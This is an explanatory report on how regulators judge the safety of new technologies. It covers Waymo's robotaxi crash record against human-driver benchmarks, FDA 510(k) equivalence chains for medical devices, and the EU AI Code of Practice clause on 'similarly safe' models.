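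In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated cars than for traditional ones, and only 3% wanted less strict standards. In the same survey, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that a car detects and responds to people and objects as well as a human driver would.

These answers support a higher standard but don't show how much higher it should be, or whether respondents wanted tougher tests, fewer deaths or both. Older research on risk gives numbers, but they depend heavily on whether people choose the risk. Junietz and colleagues report that people accept yearly risks of death of up to about 10⁻² in voluntary activities such as dangerous sports, compared with 10⁻⁶ for involuntary ones. The risk from an automated car is voluntary for a passenger who chooses to ride in it but involuntary for a pedestrian crossing in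 front of it.

### Objections to a net balance

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has been a prominent critic of judging automated cars by net harm alone. He and Wagner consider a positive risk balance a reasonable goal, but warn against basing it on a national death rate. A credible target should also account for where the car will drive and whether it puts vulnerable road users at greater risk.

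Suppose that human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while automated cars kill 50 occupants and 35 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall from 100 to 85, but pedestrian deaths rise by 75%. The automated cars pass if only total deaths count, even though their buyers gain most and pedestrians bear the extra risk.

A regulator could require that no group be worse off, but would then reject a car that saves 15 lives. It would usually be better to approve the car only for roads with few pedestrians, or at lower speeds in towns, until its developer fixes the problem. A separate limit for people outside the car, like the one Junietz and colleagues propose, would at least reveal the shift in risk.

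A good average also doesn't excuse negligent driving. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't use twenty years without an accident as a defence. Koopman and Wagner mention aiming for no at-fault losses as one alternative to a positive balance. The UN draft's ban on causing collisions has a similar aim, and the British Act separately requires an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

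No complex system can meet an absolute ban on errors, however, and enforcing one could keep a car that would save many lives off the road. A regulator can use total harm to decide whether a fleet should operate, and still hold its operator responsible for each negligent crash and require a repair.

Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have also argued that safety includes more than net physical or monetary harm. Nolte and colleagues agree that counting only such harm is inadequate, but reply that existing definitions of risk are already broad enough. They prefer to ask which of the things people value are harmed by a car, including mobility and respect for the law. For example, a very cautious car might avoid crashes by stopping constantly, but its users would lose much of the benefit they bought it for.

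The objection about timing is the hardest to answer, because regulators have to decide before a fleet has had enough crashes to measure. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who collects 100 million miles of road data, uses them for 10 billion miles of simulation and then drives 10 million miles in tests. A dangerous event that occurs on average once every 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of never appearing in the road data, and the simulation won't include it unless someone has thought of it. If there are 50 such events, about 18 will be missing from the road data, and together those 18 will occur about once every 5.4 million miles.

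Koopman and Wagner would let a developer launch without statistical proof of safety if practicable testing and sound engineering give good reason to expect acceptable safety. The developer must also have a strong safety culture and commit to learning from the cars in service, including from near misses, rather than waiting for several people to die. They call this approach a "positive trust balance". Junietz and colleagues also think that nobody can prove the required safety before launch. Both positions are compatible with the early start that Kalra and Groves wanted, provided that somebody monitors the results closely.

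Such monitoring needs the distance driven as well as crash counts. Consumer Reports has asked American regulators to require companies to report how far their cars drive with the automated system engaged, because ten crashes in a million miles and ten in a hundred million would otherwise look the same.

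## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that over that distance they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. No other company has published a comparable record, so Waymo's is the fullest comparison so far between an automated system and what it would replace.

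Waymo's crash record is strong evidence about ordinary crashes, but much weaker evidence about deaths, which are rare, and about faults that many cars share.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required since 2021. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of distance driven in the counties where Waymo operates. This benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles.

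Dense districts have more crashes per mile than less dense ones, so Waymo weights the human benchmark by where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If robotaxis do three quarters of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the benchmark is 3.25 crashes per million miles, even if most human driving is in the suburbs.

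Human drivers' crashes are also recorded less completely than Waymo's. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. To correct for this, Waymo multiplies the recorded rate of human injury crashes by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. The French guides use a factor of about three for the same problem, so the right correction is uncertain. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are on those measures.

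Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which avoids the mismatch that appears to affect the French road targets. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make it look about 75% more dangerous than it is.

Human drivers crash more often late at night, but Waymo still cannot adjust for time of day because the distance data are annual averages. None of its cities gets much snow, so the comparison cannot show how the cars would do in a northern winter.

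### Fewer crashes of most kinds

The newest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current distance, and uses a method that Waymo still applies. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes of this type were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with airbag deployments were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

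Waymo's newer data show a similar pattern. The table compares the number of injury crashes Waymo had over 271.3 million miles with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
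| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All types, including others | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

With 183 crashes, the 95% interval for the total reduction is roughly 79% to 85% from chance variation alone. For serious injuries and deaths, Waymo's percentages imply 3 crashes against about 58 expected, and the interval widens to roughly 85% to 99%. Neither interval accounts for error in the benchmark. The count of three could also be too low, because Waymo sets a case aside as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

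Koopman and Wagner warned that a lower total can hide a greater risk to vulnerable road users. Waymo's record does not show this, since its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the average. The smallest reduction is for front-to-rear crashes, which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of these by hitting the robotaxi from behind, which Waymo's software can do less to prevent.

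### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The researchers read the reports on automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, rather than estimating how many human drivers' crashes go unreported.

The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and events that did not count, such as a car driving over small debris, left 736 crashes. They judged 159 of these reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of the 159 involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of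 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

These judgements are subjective, but the researchers tried to err against Waymo by counting every "maybe" as a crash. They found that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice and were struck from behind 13 times.

The two analyses agree less closely for individual cities. The table shows injury crashes per million miles. The fourth column leaves out Waymo's correction for unreported crashes so it can be compared with the human rate in the last column, which is also uncorrected.

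| City | Waymo's rate | Waymo's human benchmark | Benchmark without correction | Human rate, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two estimates of the human crash rate are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's estimate is 3.6 times that of Teoh and colleagues. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's weighting is sensible in principle, since a downtown robotaxi replaces downtown driving. It also has a very large effect in a city that provides 30% of Waymo's miles.

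Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles includes any injury that somebody alleged, while the overall human rate in the IIHS study, 1.49, includes only injuries in police records. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, yet its rate is still 55% lower. Waymo's advantage in ordinary crashes is therefore hard to explain away, though its size is debatable and depends heavily on how the comparison is made.

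A relative test can pass a system in one city and fail it in another where it crashes less often. The French factor of 0.2 requires a crash rate 80% below that of human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but only 71% below it in Phoenix, so it would pass in San Francisco and fail in Phoenix. Its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix, and would fail there only because the human drivers are safer too.

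Critics have other objections to the comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that "average" drivers include distracted and impaired people. That objection is sound, but Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on present traffic. It does use a model of a sober, attentive driver when it tests how well its software avoids collisions. The article also notes that a higher share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. This point is weak because robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, and nobody has published the day and night mileage needed to check.

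Human taxi drivers are another natural group to compare Waymo with. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made an early comparison with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but it had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo. Waymo says there are still no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers that would allow such a comparison across a wide range of crashes.

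Waymo's result also cannot be extended to other robotaxi companies, because most publish little or nothing about their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports to NHTSA by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. That method can show that intersection crashes make up a relatively small share of a company's crashes, but not whether its overall crash rate is low.

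### Insurance claims and empty cars

Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results for 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with human drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

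Waymo's rate of injury claims was 8% of the rate for human drivers overall and 10% of the rate for human drivers in new cars, so new cars must have about 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Better equipment therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. The study is not independent of Waymo, but it doesn't rely on police reports.

Robotaxis have another advantage in injury statistics because they often drive with nobody inside. Teoh and colleagues found that the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in their sample. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown level of harm, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo. If the crashes with empty cars had involved harm as often as those with occupied cars, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and the 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 74%. Waymo replies that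 airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

Empty driving also makes the crash reduction smaller per passenger mile than per vehicle mile. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every passenger mile, an 82% reduction per vehicle mile becomes a 64% reduction per passenger mile. The 64% figure is more relevant to someone who would otherwise drive themselves. Human taxi drivers also cover empty miles, so the reduction is closer to 82% for someone who would otherwise take a taxi. Someone who takes a robotaxi instead of the metro may add to the danger on the road.

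### Deaths and the rule of three

Fatal crashes are too rare for these methods to work quickly. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So after n miles without a fatal crash, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The American death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸), or 250 million, miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is below 1.2. It would have to drive about 2.4 billion km (1.5 billion miles) without one to show that it meets the French target of 1.26 × 10⁻⁹ per km.

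Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but it does not report fatal crashes separately. It includes them in its total for serious injuries and deaths, which is three, so anywhere from zero to three could have been fatal. Each fatal crash raises the distance needed.

| Fatal crashes so far | Upper limit after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million miles | Distance needed to show a rate below 1.2 | Distance needed for the French target |
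|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 250 million miles | 2.4 billion km |
| 1 | 1.7 | 395 million miles | 3.8 billion km |
| 2 | 2.3 | 525 million miles | 5.0 billion km |
| 3 | 2.9 | 646 million miles | 6.2 billion km |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are about 437 million km, less than a fifth of the smallest distance in the last column. Waymo added about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 in the four cities with figures for both dates. At that pace, it would need over six more years to reach the French figure, even with no fatal crashes.

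The national death rate is also a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer one. On ordinary roads in Waymo's areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over its whole distance. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo had been involved in at most one. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that the researchers studied, but at the human rate there would have been a one-in-three chance of the same result.

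Waymo says that its mileage is too low to find a significant difference in deaths. It cites other evidence, including simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The fall in serious injuries is probably better evidence, because it comes from real traffic. Together, the simulations and the injury data make it likely that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, but they don't show how many fewer.

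One death can change the statistics, so it matters which deaths are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The crash happened after the period covered by Waymo's latest data, and Waymo's comparison does not yet include Dallas. Waymo counts a crash if anything hits its robotaxi in traffic, whoever is to blame. That is fair as long as the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not to blame.

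The rule of three also assumes a constant death rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software and cars. If a regulator trusted only the 92 million miles from early 2026, even zero deaths would rule out only rates above 3.3 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than either human rate. Pooling all the miles is reasonable if the software improves steadily, but an update can also introduce a new fault.

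### Faults that a whole fleet shares

Robotaxis running the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make mistakes separately. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). An earlier recall concerned cars that had driven past stopped school buses. The construction sites were on freeways, which Waymo's benchmark leaves out, and passing a school bus appears in a crash record only if the car hits something.

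A fleet can also fail by stopping, as many Waymo cars did at once during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A hundred robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights could block an ambulance, while one human driver who freezes there is only a nuisance. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods.

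Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped robotaxi, but excludes those in which nothing touches the robotaxi, such as when a driver swerves around it and hits a cyclist. Police records treat human-driven cars the same way, but the rule still omits more harm from robotaxis than from human drivers if robotaxis block streets in large numbers and human drivers do not. Neither set of figures includes patients who die in delayed ambulances.

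Shared faults can also make the crash record misleading. Suppose that human drivers would kill six people a year over the distance that a robotaxi fleet covers. The fleet's ordinary crashes kill one person a year, but once every ten years, on average, a faulty update kills 50 people in a day. The fleet therefore also kills six people a year on average. But there is a 74% chance that three years will pass without such a day, and the record would then show about three deaths, compared with the 18 expected from human drivers.

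A larger fleet would collect miles faster but wouldn't solve this problem, because a fault in shared software is a single event no matter how many cars run it. The rule of three therefore has to be applied to years or software updates rather than miles. Six years without a fleet-wide disaster show only that such disasters happen less than once every two years on average.

Shared software has an advantage too, since one repair can correct every car. A company can also try an update on a few cars first. If a fault causes one crash per 10,000 miles and each car drives 150 miles a day, a fleet of 4,000 would have 60 crashes a day, while a trial group of 100 would have one or two. A trial is less likely to catch faults that appear only in a flood or a power cut, because it may end before either happens.

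A single robotaxi can also cause unusual harm. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian and, according to Teoh and colleagues, probably made the injuries worse. Cruise ended its driverless service that month. Some human drivers have also dragged people, but a driver who knew someone was under the car would normally stop.

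Waymo's method would count this as one crash, classified by the worst injury anyone suffered. If the first vehicle had already injured the pedestrian seriously, the dragging would add nothing to the total, even though an investigator looking for dangerous behaviour would treat it as the most important part of the event.

### Whether a lower total is enough

On present evidence, taking Waymo's cars off the streets of these cities would probably lead to more injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Even if the true number is half that, construction sites and blocked junctions would have to cause a lot of unrecorded harm to cancel the benefit. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the American association of state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting harm from human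 drivers.

Others think beating human drivers is too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls it better than nothing but still "an unlivable standard". This is a good argument for demanding further improvement and for making streets safer in other ways, but a poor one for keeping the more dangerous human drivers in the meantime.

A lower total is a weaker reason to expand the service without limit. If all the robotaxis in a city stop, other drivers can usually get past when robotaxis are 1% of traffic, but the city comes to a standstill when they are half. Ordinary crashes increase roughly in proportion to distance driven, but the harm from a fault shared by all the cars can grow much faster, so a good record with a few thousand cars doesn't show what would happen with a million.

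French tram engineers are not allowed to offset a greater risk of collective accidents with fewer individual ones. It would make sense to separate the two risks for robotaxis as well, using crash totals to judge everyday driving and setting specific requirements for faults that affect many cars at once. For example, an operator could be required to show that its cars can clear a junction when the traffic lights fail, or that no single update reaches the whole fleet at once. The French rules for driverless road vehicles already require a remote command that stops every vehicle. That command would help after a dangerous update but would add to the problem in a power cut, so the operator also needs a way to move the cars.

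Regulators would need better data to enforce such requirements. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Like Consumer Reports, Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage, and they also want it broken down by month and place. Regulators would also need reports of blocked roads and other failures that don't involve a collision, which can't be compared with a human crash rate.

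## Accepting a new product because it resembles an approved one: medical devices and AI models

Waymo's robotaxis replaced human drivers, but future robotaxis will mostly replace older ones. A regulator could then accept each new version because it resembles the last. American medical device law has largely worked this way since 1976. A manufacturer can usually sell a new device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The procedure is called 510(k), after a section of the law. In 2025 the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models applied a narrower version of this idea.

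### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh et al., 2013) traced the implant's predicates, their predicates, and so on, and found 95 different devices.

The chain could have been fairly short. If every device cited three predicates and none overlapped, four generations of predicates would include 120 devices. A manufacturer can also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so a new implant may combine features that no earlier one had together. The French tram guide discourages this kind of mixing.

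These chains can lead back to devices sold before the 1976 law, and Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many predicates were never assessed for safety and effectiveness. A finding of substantial equivalence means only that the FDA considers the new device no less safe and effective than its predicate. A device can serve as a predicate even if its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled it, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

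DePuy began recalling the ASR XL on 23 August 2010, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011). This was about 25 months after clearance, so a two-year minimum like the one in the French guide would have kept other manufacturers from using the implant as a reference until about a month before the recall.

Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory affairs professionals, wrote that Australia's joint registry showed a high rate of revisions (repeat operations on the implant) after nine months, compared with all other conventional total hip replacements. The rate then became much worse. They argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, and that the FDA had cleared a device that "was never shown to be safe and effective".

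This is good evidence that a chain of comparisons can let a dangerous device through. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose an implant that had already failed.

Since 2016, the FDA has required manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to obtain premarket approval, a stricter procedure that demands direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. In draft guidance in 2023, it also advised manufacturers in general to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. This is close to the French requirement for a favourable record, but it is only advice.

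### AI-based medical devices

Nearly all AI-based devices have reached the American market through 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared from 1995 to 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through a procedure for new types of device with no suitable predicate, and three through premarket approval. Only 368 had public information on the type of study behind them, and six of those studies were randomised trials.

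*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that the 155 AI-based devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 relied on 141 different main predicates, the earlier devices they were compared with. Of these predicates, 137 had also been cleared through 510(k). Manufacturers therefore almost always compared a new device with one that the FDA had also accepted by comparison.

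About a third of the predicates, 50 of the 141, did not use AI. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because software trained on examples can fail in ways that older software could not. For instance, a program trained on images from one kind of scanner may make mistakes with another, while a predicate that measured the same thing by a fixed formula might not. The two products can look equivalent unless someone tests for the new kind of failure.

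The chains can also grow quickly. Where more than one device from 2024 used the same predicate, the median time between the predicate's clearance and its reuse was 1.4 years. That figure covers only 14 predicates, but such a short gap leaves little time for problems to appear.

Manufacturers sometimes advertise capabilities that the comparison with an approved device did not cover. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the advertising for 119 devices with their clearance summaries. The advertising for 12.6% of the devices promised AI capabilities that did not match the clearance, and another 6.7% were debatable.

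Two devices can each be equivalent to a predicate without being equivalent to each other. If A differs slightly from B, and B differs slightly from C, the difference between A and C may not be slight. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses deposits in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance does not certify that today's devices give comparable results or benefit patients.

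### How small losses add up

This causes baseline drift. Suppose each new generation of a device may be 5% more dangerous than the last, because a difference that small falls within the margin of error. After n generations, the risk could be 1.05ⁿ times the original. It could therefore double in about 14 generations (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98), even though every device passed its comparison. At 1.4 years per generation, that would take about 20 years.

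| Unnoticed increase per generation | Generations until risk doubles | Risk after 14 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 70 | 1.15 times the original |
| 5% | About 14 | 1.98 times |
| 10% | About 7 | 3.8 times |
| 30% | About 3 | 39 times |

The case in the last row could happen in practice. Among the AI-based devices with a published sample size, the median study had 300 participants. If a device fails in 10% of patients, chance alone can move the result of a 300-patient study by more than three percentage points in either direction. A device with a true failure rate of 13%, or 30% higher, could therefore easily pass. Researchers would need roughly 58,000 patients for each device to reliably detect an increase from 10% to 10.5%.

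These calculations assume that every generation gets worse. If each were equally likely to be 5% better or 5% worse, the changes would partly cancel out, and the typical change after 14 generations would be only about 20% in either direction. Technical progress may also make devices safer. None of the studies above measured whether AI-based devices have become more dangerous from one generation to the next, so such drift is possible but unproven. Still, a manufacturer under pressure to cut costs has a reason to use up whatever margin the test allows.

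A regulator can prevent drift by also comparing each new device with the original, which keeps the total loss within 5% after any number of generations. But the original may become a very low standard as technology improves. The state-of-the-art clause in the French tram decree guards against this. An absolute limit such as MEM would also stop the drift, but only once the risk had risen to that limit.

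### The EU clause on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models because such models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet those duties. Developers who sign it must assess at least four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They have fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

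Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the purpose with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small versions of its Claude models. If Anthropic trained all three at once, demonstrated that Opus was safe and gave the smaller two similar safeguards, it could put most of the work into Opus. This is sensible because expert evaluators are scarce, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code, and evaluators might learn little more from three separate rounds of testing than from one.

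A developer compares models one risk at a time, so a new model could count as similarly safe on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

To serve as a reference, a model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. In the second case, its developer must have found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The developer making the comparison must also know enough about the reference's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the Code, developers count as knowing enough about their own models, but they count as knowing enough about another company's model only if they have everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference's risks are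 unacceptable.

The exception for models released before July 2025 resembles the American treatment of devices older than the 1976 law, since neither the models nor the devices had to pass the new test. The exception probably matters less for AI, because a new model can't be noticeably more capable than its reference. A model from early 2025 is therefore of little use as a reference for the most powerful models of late 2026, though it could still serve for small, cheap ones.

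The new model must then meet three conditions:

- After looking for ways in which the risk could arise, the developer foresees no scenario materially different from those for the reference.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within "a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and the developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
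- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or the model's access to tools and other resources that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information about the reference. But the Code gives no figure for that margin or for a "negligible" difference in scores. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model that would answer 90% correctly in the long run can score four percentage points higher or lower by chance. Developers could therefore reach different conclusions from the same results.

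### Less outside scrutiny

The table shows the duties that the clause eases.

| Ordinary duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model before release | No such duty for the risk in question |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | No such duty for the risk in question |
| Update the report on the developer's most capable models at least every six months | No such duty if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
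| Publish a summary of the report where this is needed to assess or reduce risks | No such duty |

A developer whose models all qualify also doesn't have to publish a summary of its general safety framework. It must still assess each model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the AI Office. The report must justify any use of the clause.

The clause is therefore much weaker than 510(k), under which equivalence largely replaces direct proof that a device is safe. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, says the exemption from outside testing covers a model "already proven comparably safe". This overstates how strict the test is, because a developer that knows of no important difference can meet the third condition without proving anything.

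All the eased duties concern what outsiders can see or test, so if a developer wrongly concludes that a model is similarly safe, independent evaluators lose access that could have helped them find the mistake. A narrower exemption might have shortened the outside tests instead of removing them, for example by having evaluators check only whether the two models are alike.

### The Code beside the French tests

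STRMTG's guide for trams has stricter tests than the Code in several respects.

| | French tram guide | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | At least two years | No minimum |
| Record of the reference | No accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect | No reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable |
| Differences from the reference | Engineers must identify every gap | Developer must know of none that would foreseeably increase the risk materially |
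| Progress since the reference | Engineers must remove or justify gaps with current standards | Developer must apply its current acceptance criteria to the new model |
| Who checks the comparison | An independent body, before the system opens | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office |

A two-year minimum would be impractical for AI, since developers replace their models so often that a two-year-old reference would rarely be capable enough. A popular model also gets far more use in a month than a tram line does, so common faults should appear sooner. Slow harms, however, may not appear for several years. If someone uses a model's advice to develop a weapon, the model would have a clean record until someone found out.

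The lack of an independent check is a more serious omission. A tram builder has to convince an assessor that the reference is suitable, whereas an AI developer judges this itself, usually with another of its own products as the reference. The AI Office can question the reasoning, but the Code does not require the Office's agreement before release.

The Code's best protection against drift is that the developer's own limits on risk still apply alongside the comparison. For each of the four named risks, a developer must define measurable levels, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and decide whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. A series of models that each became slightly more dangerous would eventually reach one of those limits. This works only if the limits stay fixed, but developers write and revise them.

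Drift also depends on whether a model accepted through the clause can become the reference for the next one. Suppose the first model scores 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge and each successor scores one percentage point higher, which its developer treats as negligible. If each model is compared only with the one before it, the fourteenth successor can be accepted with a score of 74%, whereas if every model must be compared with the first, the developer would have to stop using the clause long before that.

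The Code doesn't explicitly settle whether a model that skipped outside testing because it was similarly safe can serve as the reference for another model. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and one passage describes the duties that a similarly safe model skips as parts of that assessment. On the most natural reading, a model that skipped outside testing hasn't completed the assessment and can't be a reference for that risk. But a developer could argue that the assessment is complete once the developer has done everything the Code required for that model. The AI Office could resolve this by stating that every comparison must go back to a model that independent evaluators have tested.

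The Code is clearer than American device rules about what happens when a reference turns out to be unsafe. The American rules can leave a recalled device available as a predicate. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving the reference can require a developer to update its reports on the models that depend on it. If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the duties it had skipped. That is a long time to postpone outside tests of a model whose reference has failed.

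### Use and enforcement by late 2026

According to Campos, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, while Meta had not signed by August 2025. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe models in a template for company safety frameworks. It is unclear whether any developer has used the clause. A developer that uses it sends its justification to the AI Office and does not have to publish a summary, so the public might not know.

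The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Article 111(3) of the AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025. Those models include some that can serve as references without a full assessment.

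The AI Office began enforcement with formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office sent the first requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk. The office could use such requests to find out who relies on the clause and which references they chose.

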